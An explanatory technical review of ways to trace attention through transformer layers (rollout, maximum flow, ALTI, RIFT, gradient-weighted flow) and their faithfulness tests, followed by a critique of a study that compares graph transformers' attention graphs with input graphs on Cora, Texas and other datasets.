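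## Tracing attention through several layers: rollout and maximum flow

An attention weight in a transformer's first layer links two tokens, but by the sixth layer it links two positions whose vectors already mix information from many tokens. If position 7 attends to position 3 in the sixth layer, it may be receiving information that position 3 got from position 1 several layers earlier. A graph of only the upper layers can therefore show the wrong words as the source of that information.

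*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input: attention rollout and attention flow. Both need only the attention matrices from a single run of the model. The main test case was a small transformer that reads the start of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. Given "the key to the cabinets", it should predict singular, because the verb agrees with "key", not "cabinets". The model has six layers of eight heads and no causal mask. An extra token called CLS collects information from the sentence, and a classifier makes the prediction from its final vector. The model was right 96% of the time, but attention in its upper layers was almost uniform, so a heatmap of those layers showed little about which words mattered.

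### The layered graph

Both methods join the attention matrices into one graph. Each token has one node for its input vector and one for its vector after each layer, so ten tokens in a six-layer model give 70 nodes. Edges run from each node to the nodes one layer below, and their weights are the attention weights averaged over heads.

Attention weights alone leave out the residual stream, which carries a token's information up through the model even if no head attends to it. Abnar and Zuidema write the vectors after an attention layer as V + AV, or (A + I)V, where V holds the vectors before the layer, A is the attention matrix and I is the identity matrix. This ignores the value matrices and the MLP. The rows of A + I sum to 2, so they divide by 2:

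$$\hat A = 0.5A + 0.5I$$

This residual correction halves every attention weight and adds 0.5 to the weight each token gives itself.

### Rollout

Rollout treats a weight as the share of information that passes along an edge. The share that passes along a whole path is the product of its weights, and an input token's score is the sum over all paths that lead to it. Multiplying the matrices computes all these sums at once:

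$$R=\hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1$$

Row i of R gives the score of every input token for position i after layer L, and each row sums to 1.

Take three tokens and two layers, and follow token 3 from the top.

| | Attention weights | With the residual correction |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, token 1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, token 2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.55, 0.05 |
| Layer 1, token 3 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.4, 0.55 |
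| Layer 2, token 3 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.4, 0.55 |

Three paths lead from token 3 at the top to token 1 at the bottom, one through each position in the middle. With the correction, their products are 0.05 × 0.8, 0.4 × 0.4 and 0.55 × 0.05, which add up to 0.2275. The same calculation gives 0.445 for token 2 and 0.3275 for token 3, so token 2 matters most.

Without the correction, the scores are 0.71, 0.18 and 0.11, and token 1 matters most. Token 3 attends mainly to position 2 in either case, but the correction changes what position 2 contains after the first layer. With the raw weights, 80% of it comes from token 1, while with the correction 55% still comes from token 2.

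### Maximum flow

Attention flow treats the weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes, so a single path can carry only as much as its narrowest edge. A maximum-flow algorithm finds the most that can flow between the top node and a given input token without exceeding any edge's capacity. The flow into each node along the way must equal the flow out of it.

In the example with the correction, the three paths to token 1 can carry 0.05, 0.4 and 0.05, so its score is 0.5. Token 2 scores 0.85 and token 3 scores 0.65. With only two layers, no two paths share an edge, so adding up the smallest capacity on each path gives the maximum flow. In deeper graphs, paths share edges, and the algorithm has to avoid counting a shared edge's capacity twice. The scores don't sum to 1 because each one comes from a separate flow problem.

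Flow is much slower to compute than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that a tenfold increase in text length multiplies computing time by about 100 for rollout and 10,000 for flow.

### Agreement with word removal

Abnar and Zuidema checked both methods by replacing each word in turn with a token meaning "unknown" and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives the average rank correlation between these changes and the scores for the CLS token, over 2,000 sentences.

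| Scores traced from | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At the final layer, both methods are far better than raw attention. But raw attention in the *first* layer reaches 0.69, so tracing the weights through all six layers gained almost nothing over reading the first matrix. In the first layer, the residual correction only raises the score of CLS itself and leaves the order of all the other tokens unchanged, so the fall from 0.69 to 0.32 in the first column seems to come from that one token.

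The traces can help explain a mistake. In one sentence that the model got wrong, both methods gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the verb's subject, and replacing it with a singular noun flipped the prediction.

The results were much weaker on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT trained here to judge the sentiment of film reviews. Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients on 100 examples. The final-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, compared with 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61 for the smaller model on the simple grammatical task of the verb experiment.

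Results for image models are also mixed. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) scores methods by deletion curves, where lower is better. On one dataset, rollout scored 0.21 and final-layer attention scored 0.37. On another dataset, rollout again beat final-layer attention, but a method that masks parts of the image and observes the output beat both.

### How much each layer mixes

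The residual correction assumes that attention and the residual stream contribute equally. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured the actual proportions in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. They split each vector that leaves an attention block into a part from other tokens and a part from the token's own earlier vector. The mixing ratio is the length of the first part divided by the sum of the two lengths.

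The mixing ratio averaged 19% in BERT-base and 16% in RoBERTa-base, a similar model, whereas the half-and-half correction implies 48% to 49%. Within BERT-base the ratio ranged from about 1% to 61%, so no single constant would fit every token and layer. Attention heads tend to shrink the vectors they copy, so their output is small compared with the residual stream.

In the worked example, if attention gets a weight of 0.2 and the residual stream 0.8, token 3 draws 18% of its vector from other tokens in each layer, close to BERT-base's average. Rollout then gives tokens 1, 2 and 3 scores of about 0.06, 0.26 and 0.68. The most important token is token 1 with no correction, token 2 with the standard correction, and token 3 with this more realistic one.

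Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, estimated the weight separately for each layer from the model's own vectors. They used rollout to predict the average influence of tokens at each position, and compared this profile with measured influence in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average distance between the two profiles was 0.62 for rollout without a residual term and 0.09 with the estimated weights. The estimated weights improved on the fixed half by about as much. This is good evidence that the fixed half is a poor assumption, but it does not show that the improved rollout can pick out the important words in a particular prompt, because the profiles are averages over many texts.

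### The bias towards early tokens

Abnar and Zuidema's model had no causal mask, and they warned that both methods would favour early tokens in models that have one. Suppose four tokens each attend evenly to themselves and everything before them. After one layer, the fourth token's attention is split equally among all four. After two layers, rollout without the residual correction gives the four tokens scores of 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06 for their contribution to the fourth. The first token scores highest because all the later tokens already include information from it after the first layer. With the standard correction, the scores are 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39. Accounting for the residual stream returns some weight to the latest token, so the scores form a U-shape with the middle tokens lowest. Herasimchyk and colleagues find the same shape in real language models.

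*RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) explains the bias by counting paths. In a causal model with 28 layers, 28 paths lead to the answer position from the token just before it, and about 3 × 10²⁷ lead there from a token 100 places back. If every edge had the same weight, flow would grow in proportion to a token's distance from the answer, and rollout would grow roughly as the 27th power of that distance.

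The bias has a second cause in flow. Information from a token can reach the answer only through that token's position and later ones, so the flow cannot exceed the total weight that the answer position gives to those positions in the last layer. This limit is higher for earlier tokens, whatever the words are, because it includes more positions. In an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, Jin and colleagues found that the flow equalled this limit exactly. The scores of two neighbouring tokens therefore differed by one token's last-layer weight, and the extra computation added no information beyond the last layer's matrix. In three Qwen3 models, flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts.

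Abnar and Zuidema suggested correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) extends flow to models that generate text and normalises the scores so that they don't depend on position. This normalisation can remove the trend, but it can't restore information about lower layers that the flow never captured.

### Weighting edges by what they carry

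Another fix changes the edge weights. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of the transformed value vector, the measure behind their finding about BERT's separator token. BERT's attention weights were almost unrelated to a word's frequency rank (rank correlation 0.06), but the vector lengths had a correlation of 0.75 with it, so rarer words tended to have longer vectors. BERT reduces the contribution of common words by shortening their vectors, which an ordinary attention graph doesn't show.

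They also tested these edges on a German-to-English translation model by comparing them with human judgements of which words correspond. For each English word, they chose the German word with the strongest edge. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with vector lengths. A standard word-alignment program, fast_align, had an error rate of 28.4%.

Length still ignores direction. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, introduced ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), which scores an edge by how close its vector lies to the attention block's output:

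$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\big)}$$

Here y_i is the output at position i, and T_i(x_j) is the part of y_i that comes from token j, including the residual stream when j = i. The double bars with a subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. Ferrando and colleagues chose this measure because a few coordinates in these models are very large and would dominate the ordinary length, which squares each coordinate.

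Suppose three tokens contribute (3, 0), (1, 2) and (0, −1), which add up to an output of (4, 1). The output's size is 5, and the three vectors lie at distances of 2, 4 and 6 from it. Subtracting each distance from 5 and replacing negative results with zero gives 3, 1 and 0. Dividing these by their total gives edge weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The first two vectors are the same size on this measure, but the first accounts for more of the output.

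ALTI then multiplies the layers' matrices, as rollout does. It needs no separate residual correction because the edges already include the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues tested it by removing the highest-ranked tokens, up to half of the text, and recording the average fall in the probability of the predicted answer. These are the results for BERT, where higher is better:

| Method | Single sentences (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDb) | Verb agreement |
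|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc (vector lengths, combined by rollout) | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

Integrated gradients sums gradients over a series of inputs between a blank text and the real one. Rollout did worse than every other method in the comparison on the verb sentences, which come from the dataset that Abnar and Zuidema used. Rollout therefore fails in BERT on nearly the same task that had made it look promising in a small model.

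Much of the improvement comes from scoring the edges better. Ferrando and colleagues kept the matrix multiplication and changed only the edge scores. On single sentences, the probability fell by 0.134 when the scores were based on vector lengths and by 0.30 when they were based on distances to the output. Both versions used Euclidean length in this test.

### Adding the model's output

ALTI doesn't include the classifier applied to the final vector. Its scores are therefore the same for every possible answer, and a token can rank highly for information that the classifier doesn't use. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) similarly objects that attention-based methods in general, including rollout, trace routes inside the model but don't measure a token's influence on the prediction.

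*Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) keeps the maximum-flow calculation but changes the capacities. In its best version, an edge's capacity is its attention weight times the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight, with negative values set to zero and the heads averaged. The gradient ties the capacity to the prediction, so an edge has a large capacity only if the model uses it and strengthening it would raise the chosen output.

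They compute a single flow for all the input tokens together, and maximizing the total flow may not determine each token's score. Suppose tokens a and b could each fill the same edge of capacity 1 on the way to the output. Sending 1 from a and nothing from b gives the maximum, and so does sending 0.5 from each. Abnar and Zuidema's version avoids this ambiguity because it solves a separate maximum-flow problem for each token and uses only the size of the maximum.

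Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) claimed in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that attention flows are Shapley values. In game theory, a Shapley value is a member's fair share of a group's earnings, calculated by averaging what that member would add to each possible subgroup. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht argue that the flows can't be Shapley values if they are not unique. To make the solution unique, they add a penalty that grows as the flow along an edge approaches zero or the edge's capacity. This solution would split the flow evenly in the example, and they prove that its scores are Shapley values.

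The proof defines the value of a group of tokens as the sum of their flows. A token therefore adds its own flow to any group it joins, so its Shapley value equals its flow by construction. This property makes the division of credit among tokens consistent within the graph, but it doesn't show that the graph describes what the prediction depends on.

The evidence for that has to come from removal tests. In five text-classification tasks, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked 10% to 90% of the tokens, starting with the highest-ranked. Their best version caused the largest fall in probability on four of the five. On film reviews, the average fall was 0.498, against 0.313 for plain flow and 0.354 for rollout. Using the gradients alone as capacities gave 0.491, so the attention weights added little there. On two other datasets, the best version beat integrated gradients by only 0.005. Rollout did worse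 than raw final attention on four of the five datasets. The comparison did not include ALTI, and their method's running time increases with text length.

### One strong route

Most of these tests used models that classify text and have no causal mask. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) studied Llama and Mistral, two families of open models that generate text. A common test removes words at random, with probabilities set by their scores. Huang and Chan found that methods with higher average scores keep more words in this test, which can make them look better. When they kept the expected number of words the same across methods, removing the words that last-layer attention ranked highly had about the same average effect as removing words by random scores. Attention beat random scores at choosing words to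 *keep*, but no method was clearly best at that. They did not test rollout or flow.

Jin and colleagues ran this experiment in October 2026 on three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model. Each model had to look up a value in a list of records or copy a word from a Wikipedia paragraph. The researchers replaced 12 tokens in each prompt, one at a time, with tokens of the same kind, such as one filler word with another. This keeps the text closer to normal than deleting words or inserting "unknown" tokens. They replaced each token twice and averaged the sizes of the two resulting changes in the model's preference for its answer.

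Their own method, RIFT (Resistance-based Information Flow in Transformers), uses the same layered graph as rollout and the same half-and-half correction, but it scores a token by its single best path. Each edge has a resistance of one divided by its weight, and the best path is the one with the lowest total resistance. The token's score is one divided by that total. In the worked example, the best path from token 1 has a resistance of 1/0.4 + 1/0.4 = 5, so token 1 scores 0.2. Token 2 scores 0.23 and token 3 scores 0.275. An edge with a weight of 0.01 adds 100 to the total, so one weak edge gives the whole path a low score. Because only the best path counts, extra weak paths don't raise a token's score, however many there are.

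RIFT's scores had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with the measured effects, depending on the dataset. This is close to the limit set by noise in the test, since the effects of two different replacements of the same token had a correlation of only 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT's correlation was higher than those of rollout, flow and simple distance from the answer on all nine datasets, by 0.23 to 0.88. At least one of these three methods must have had a negative correlation on some dataset, since RIFT's never exceeded 0.68. Jin and colleagues fixed the code and the criteria for success before measuring the effects on these prompts, so they are unlikely to have chosen a favourable comparison afterwards.

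The effect of replacing a token hardly depended on its position, so scores that mostly track position were bound to do badly. This is consistent with the U-shaped profiles of Herasimchyk and colleagues, because an average over many texts can favour the first and last positions even though the token that matters in a single prompt is wherever the answer is.

The tasks also suited a method that finds one strong path. In at least 94% of prompts, the best path from the token that held the answer reached the final position in a single jump, because the final position attended to that token directly. Attention rollout and flow were meant for information that passes through several positions. Of Jin and colleagues' tasks, only a two-step lookup, in which one record names the key to another, clearly involves such intermediate steps.

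## Attention graphs of small graph transformers on seven datasets

In a 2025 paper for a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, El and colleagues compared the attention of small graph transformers with the edges of their input graphs on seven public datasets. They combined attention across layers by multiplying the attention matrices, as rollout does. They concluded that unrestricted attention does not reproduce the input graph, and that models with similar accuracy can use different algorithms. Their results support the claim about the input graph, although the unrestricted model apparently never received the edges. The evidence for different algorithms is weaker, because different attention patterns can have the same effect on a node's classification.

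### Node classification and homophily

In node classification, a model predicts a label for each node of a graph. In the Cora dataset, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers, the edges are citations and the labels are seven research topics. The model receives a list of the words that occur in each abstract. El and colleagues trained the model on the labels of 40% of the nodes, used 30% for validation and measured accuracy on the remaining 30%.

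A paper's neighbours help to predict its topic if papers mostly cite others on the same topic. This tendency of edges to join nodes of the same class is called homophily. In a graph with heterophily, edges mostly join nodes of different classes. The simplest measure, edge homophily, is the share of edges whose two ends have the same label. It can mislead when one class is large, because many edges would then fall within that class by chance. Adjusted homophily corrects for this:

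$$h_{\text{adj}}=\frac{h_{\text{edge}}-s}{1-s}$$

Here s is the share of same-class edges expected by chance. The result is 1 if every edge joins nodes of the same class, 0 if same-class edges are as common as expected by chance, and negative if they are less common. In the Texas dataset, 10.8% of edges join pages of the same class, compared with about 29% expected by chance, so the adjusted value is −0.26.

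| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Share of all pairs with an edge | Adjusted homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 10,556 | 0.14% | 0.77 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 9,104 | 0.08% | 0.67 |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 36,101 | 0.70% | 0.03 |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 217,073 | 0.80% | 0.01 |
| Cornell | 183 | 298 | 0.89% | −0.21 |
| Texas | 183 | 325 | 0.97% | −0.26 |
| Wisconsin | 251 | 515 | 0.82% | −0.15 |

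Citeseer is another citation network. Chameleon and Squirrel contain Wikipedia articles on those subjects, with hyperlinks as edges and classes based on monthly traffic. Each of the last three contains one university's web pages, classified by type of page. El and colleagues mostly call all five web graphs heterophilous, but in Chameleon and Squirrel the links are almost unrelated to whether two articles share a class.

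The web graphs have known weaknesses as tests. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes the traffic classes as artificial and points out that many nodes in the two Wikipedia graphs share the same neighbours. The university graphs are tiny. A 30% test set for Texas has about 55 pages, so one page is worth almost two percentage points. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) notes that one of the five Texas classes contains a single page.

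### Four ways of weighting the nodes

All four of El and colleagues' models update a node by the same rule:

$$h_i'=\text{FFN}\Big(h_i+\sum_j w_{ij}V_j\Big)$$

Here h_i is the current vector of node i, V_j is the value vector of node j, and FFN is the feed-forward network. The models differ only in the weights w_ij.

| Model | Attends to | Weight | Established design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed local | Neighbours | 1/√(d_i d_j), where d is a node's number of edges | Graph convolutional network |
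| Learned local | Neighbours | Softmax of the query-key scores | Graph attention network |
| Biased dense | All nodes | Softmax of the scores plus a distance bias | Graphormer |
| Unbiased dense | All nodes | Softmax of the scores | Ordinary transformer |

The distance bias is one divided by the length of the shortest path between two nodes, so it is 1 for a neighbour, 0.5 for a node two steps away, and close to 0 for a distant one. If all the query-key scores were equal, a neighbour would get about 1.65 (e^0.5) times the weight of a node two steps away.

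The unbiased dense model has no mask or bias, and the paper describes no positional encodings. If it uses none, the model never receives the graph's edges, so it can favour a node's neighbours only if something in the two nodes' words leads it to.

El and colleagues trained each design with one or two layers and one or two heads, except the fixed local model, which had only one head because a second would serve no purpose. The vectors had 128 dimensions, and each accuracy is an average over ten runs.

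### Accuracy with and without the edges

These are the accuracies of the two-layer models with one head:

| Dataset | Fixed local | Learned local | Biased dense | Unbiased dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Citeseer | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Chameleon | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Squirrel | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Cornell | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
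| Texas | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Wisconsin | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

On the citation networks, the models given the edges do much better. On the Wikipedia graphs, the learned local and biased dense models are clearly ahead. The unbiased model leads on the university graphs, but often by no more than the standard deviation between runs, which was 3 to 9 points in this configuration. *On Local Aggregation in Heterophilic Graphs* (2021) found test accuracy on these three graphs too noisy to show that any of the methods it compared was significantly better than the others.

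El and colleagues suggest that the unbiased model does well on the university graphs because long-range interactions matter there. It may instead do well because it doesn't mix in information from neighbouring pages, which mostly belong to other classes. One could tell these explanations apart by comparing the model with an MLP that classifies each page from its own words alone. El and colleagues did not train one, but others have on the same datasets.

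The unbiased dense model was only slightly more accurate than an MLP reported in *Meta-Weight Graph Neural Network* (2022) on Chameleon (50% against 48.5%), Squirrel (36% against 35.4%) and Texas (79% against 76.0%). On Cornell it was less accurate (72% against 77.1%). The comparison is rough because papers divide the nodes into training and test sets differently. *Is Heterophily A Real Nightmare For Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports MLP accuracies of 91% to 94% on the three university graphs, though its figures for Chameleon and Squirrel (46.7% and 31.3%) are similar to those in the 2022 paper. Still, these results are consistent with the unbiased model having gained little from attention. Its accuracy also hardly changed with more layers or heads, staying at 69% on both citation networks in all four configurations.

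### Matching thresholded attention to the input graph

To build one attention graph per model, El and colleagues averaged the heads in each layer and multiplied the layers' matrices:

$$A=A_2A_1$$

They then set every entry above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0. They called the result a quasi-adjacency matrix because it has the same form as the table of edges in the input graph. They chose the threshold so that the two tables had about the same number of edges, and compared them by F1. When the two counts are equal, F1 is the share of the kept pairs that are edges in the input graph.

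The table gives the range of F1 over the four configurations. The chance column gives the expected F1 of choosing pairs at random, assuming that the threshold kept exactly as many pairs as the input graph has edges. This equals the share of all pairs that have an edge.

| Dataset | Chance | Unbiased dense | Biased dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.14% | 0.13–0.38% | 37–62% |
| Citeseer | 0.08% | 0.13–0.69% | 28–42% |
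| Chameleon | 0.70% | 0.39–1.24% | 28–59% |
| Squirrel | 0.80% | 0.07–0.51% | 49–86% |
| Cornell | 0.89% | 0.21–1.25% | 44–61% |
| Texas | 0.97% | 0.61–3.69% | 45–58% |
| Wisconsin | 0.82% | 0.95–1.48% | 41–59% |

On graphs this sparse, an F1 below 4% can be several times better than chance. The unbiased model's highest score is eight times the chance level on Citeseer and almost four times on Texas. The overlaps are still very small: with 325 kept pairs, the Texas score means about 12 correct edges, where chance would give three.

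The chance level is exact only if the threshold worked as El and colleagues intended, which is doubtful on the larger graphs. They searched for the threshold in steps of 0.001. If every node in Cora attended evenly to all 2,708 nodes, each weight would be 0.00037, so a threshold of zero would keep all 7.3 million pairs and the next step, 0.001, would keep none. On Squirrel, the smallest step is five times the weight under even attention. El and colleagues don't report how many pairs each threshold kept.

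If p is the share of pairs with an edge and q is the share that a random choice keeps, the expected F1 is about

$$\frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

This is p when q equals p, rises to almost 2p if every pair is kept, and falls towards zero if almost none are. Squirrel's lowest score, 0.07%, is a tenth of the chance level in the table. Keeping about 9,900 random pairs instead of 217,073 would produce the same score, so the threshold may explain it more than the attention does. On Cora and Citeseer, some scores exceed 2p, so the unbiased model's attention seems to follow the citations slightly, perhaps because papers that cite each other tend to use the same words.

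A measure that needs no threshold gives broadly the same result. El and colleagues divided the average weight on a non-neighbour by the average weight on a neighbour, counting a node as its own neighbour. A ratio of 1 means that neighbours and non-neighbours receive the same average weight. For the unbiased model, the ratio ranged from 0.55 to 1.28, and it was below 1 on Citeseer in every configuration.

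Averaging per pair matters here because non-neighbours far outnumber neighbours. *Less is More* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a plain dense transformer sends most of its attention to distant nodes. It calls this "over-globalizing", and *Exploring the Global-to-Local Attention Scheme in Graph Transformers* (2025) still lists it among the limitations of graph transformers. But in Cora more than 99.8% of pairs have no edge, so a model that attended evenly would also send nearly all its attention to non-neighbours.

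The biased dense model's match with the input graph is partly built in. With equal query-key scores, a one-layer model would give every neighbour more weight than any node further away, and a suitable threshold would recover the edges exactly. A score of 28% to 86% therefore doesn't mean that the model discovered the graph. Where the score is low, training has moved the attention away from the pattern the bias alone would produce. Scores also fell with a second layer, as expected, because multiplying two local matrices adds edges between nodes two steps apart.

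However, the bias alone can't explain this model's ratio of non-neighbour to neighbour weight, which never exceeded 0.03. If we ignore self-attention, the bias could not push that ratio below 1/e, or about 0.37. Learned scores or strong self-attention must account for the difference.

### Diagonals and reference nodes

El and colleagues also plotted the quasi-adjacency matrices as black and white images. The images for the biased dense model show a strong diagonal, especially with two layers, which means that nodes attend mainly to themselves. El and colleagues suggest that the model may classify a node largely from its own features.

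The distance bias may also have contributed to the diagonal. A node's distance to itself is zero, and one divided by zero is undefined, so the programmer has to choose a bias for that case. The paper doesn't give the bias chosen. Self-links could also affect the F1 scores. On Cornell, a quasi-adjacency matrix containing only the 183 self-links would score about 55% if the comparison counted every node as linked to itself, and close to zero if it didn't. The biased model scored 44% to 61%.

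The unbiased dense model produces vertical lines instead. A vertical line is a column of the matrix in which nearly every entry passed the threshold, so almost all nodes attend to the same node. El and colleagues call such nodes reference nodes, and they resemble the attention sinks of language models. The lines are clearest in two-layer models and on the larger web graphs. El and colleagues hypothesise that the model classifies a node by comparing it with the reference nodes. In support, they note that other graph transformers benefit from an added node connected to all the others.

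Reference nodes could also explain the unusually high F1 on Texas. The 325 kept pairs are fewer than two full columns of 183 entries, so two reference nodes that happened to have six links each in the input graph would account for the 12 matches.

### Do the models use different algorithms?

El and colleagues infer from the diagonals and vertical lines that the two dense models use distinct algorithms to reach comparable accuracy on heterophilous graphs. The accuracies are comparable on Texas and Wisconsin, where they differ by at most six points. On Chameleon, the biased model is 8 to 13 points more accurate, so a difference in algorithm would not be surprising. Where the accuracies are comparable, the two patterns may still implement the same algorithm.

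Suppose every node in the unbiased model divides its attention in the same way, so w_ij equals the same number a_j for every i. The attention output is then Σ_j a_j V_j, which is the same vector for all nodes. Adding it to each node's vector can't help the model tell nodes apart, so the model has to classify each node from the node's own vector, h_i. A model whose nodes attend to themselves also classifies each node from its own vector. Both models would then be doing roughly what an MLP does, which would fit the MLP accuracies on the university graphs.

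The comparison hypothesis requires nodes of different classes to attend to the reference nodes by different amounts. The plots can't show this, because thresholding turns weights of 0.01 and 0.3 into the same white square. Sorting the rows of the original weights by class might show it.

Multiplying the layers can also create vertical lines. Take three nodes whose first layer has no reference node, followed by a second layer that attends evenly:

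$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.3&0.2\\0.4&0.4&0.2\\0.3&0.2&0.5\end{pmatrix}\qquad A_2A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.3&0.3\\0.4&0.3&0.3\\0.4&0.3&0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

With a threshold of 0.35, only the first column of the product remains, so node 1 looks like a reference node for all three nodes. In the first layer, however, node 3's attention weight was only 0.3 on node 1 and 0.5 on itself. The product has identical rows because the second layer spreads attention evenly, which averages the rows of the first. This averaging may be one reason El and colleagues saw clearer lines in two-layer models.

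The product also omits the residual connection, the h_i term in the update rule. With rollout's correction, which gives attention and the residual connection equal weight, the same two matrices would produce a diagonal at this threshold. The same attention weights can therefore look like the biased or the unbiased model's pattern, depending on how the analyst combines them. The one-layer models avoid this problem because they need no product, but their plots also omit the residual connection.

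The attention graph also leaves out value vectors, so a node that receives a lot of attention may contribute little. El and colleagues didn't measure the reference nodes' value vectors or remove a reference node to see whether accuracy fell. An untrained model would have been a useful control, because some nodes may receive more attention simply because they have long key vectors.

### Interventions on related models

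Bismuth (2026), in *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, ran the removal test on other graph transformers, which predict a property of a molecule from its atoms (23 on average). In each of 500 test molecules, Bismuth set all attention to the most-attended atom to zero in every layer, then compared the resulting error with the error after doing the same to a random atom.

Some of the models score pairs by a dot product of query and key, as El and colleagues' models do. In these, removing the most-attended atom gave 1.00 to 1.22 times the error of removing a random one, so the most-attended atom was hardly more important than any other. In GRIT, a graph transformer with a different scoring rule, the ratio was 2.06, though with only three training runs the 95% interval was wide (±0.79). When Bismuth instead redistributed the removed attention among the other atoms, GRIT's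 ratio fell to 1.35.

These results make it less likely that El and colleagues' reference nodes are essential. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Bismuth's models have ten layers and predict one number for a whole molecule. A node used as a standard of comparison might matter more when a model classifies thousands of nodes.

Xing and colleagues doubled a dense transformer's attention scores between nodes with the same label on two of the same datasets, Cora and Citeseer. Accuracy rose from 55% to 82% on Cora and from 51% to 62% on Citeseer. Based on their measurements, about 17% of the original model's attention on Cora went to nodes of the same class. Uniform attention would give 14% if the seven classes were equal in size, so the model had learned almost nothing about which nodes to attend to.

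After the change, the share was 94%. Doubling the final weights would have raised it only to about 29%, so the intervention must have been stronger. Perhaps it acted before softmax, or the model trained with it. The intervention also used the true labels, which gave the model part of the answer. The experiment shows that a dense transformer's accuracy can depend heavily on its attention, but it doesn't show that this was the case before the change.

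Multiplying attention weights across layers can work well for local attention. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, studied graph attention networks on seven datasets, including five of El and colleagues' seven. They scored an edge by multiplying its weight by the later weights on each path to the node being classified, then summing these products over all the paths. To measure the edge's real effect, they set its attention score to zero before softmax, which weakens the edge without deleting it, and recorded how far the model's confidence fell.

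In a two-layer network on Cora, the correlation between score and effect was 0.85, compared with 0.18 for the plain average of the layers' weights. But in GATv2, a later version of the same design, it was only 0.10. On Texas the two correlations were 0.78 and 0.08. On Cora, the scores still ranked an edge that changed GATv2's predicted class above one that didn't 96% of the time. How well the product works therefore depends on the model and the effect being predicted. El and colleagues' learned local model uses a third scoring rule and has a residual connection, so they would have to repeat the test on it.

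### Averaging the heads in larger models

El and colleagues call their experiments preliminary. They say that multiplying matrices may miss the non-linear steps between layers, and that a single matrix may oversimplify what different heads and layers do. They also point out that they tested only node classification, in models with at most two layers and two heads.

In *DARTS-GT*, Chakraborty and Minary (2025) describe attention-flow methods, including El and colleagues' attention graphs, as correlational. They switched off one head at a time in larger graph transformers and measured how much the model's error increased. For one peptide with 209 nodes, the most important head in GraphGPS concentrated its attention on a single node, and switching off a head with more even attention had about a third of the effect. In a standard graph transformer, however, a head with fairly even attention mattered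 more than a concentrated one. They found no reliable link between how prominent a head's attention looked and how much the head mattered, although the paper illustrates this with only a few molecules.

Their figures are also relevant to El and colleagues' decision to average the heads. For each peptide, Chakraborty and Minary took the few heads with the largest effects and listed the 10% of nodes to which each head attended most. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of nodes in both divided by the number in either. In the standard graph transformer with dense attention, the median overlap was 0.067. Two random lists of the same length would overlap by about 0.053, so the most important heads attended to almost entirely different nodes. A node that stood out in an average over such heads might not be prominent in the heads that matter most.

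## Interventions on transformers that read graphs as tokens

El and colleagues' unbiased model, whose attention did not match the input graph, apparently never received the edges. One way to supply them without a mask or a bias is to write them into the input as separate tokens. The model can then work out the graph from its input, but its attention layers don't force it to. If its attention follows the edges, training must have produced that pattern, and an analyst can test whether the output depends on it.

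### Writing a graph as a sequence

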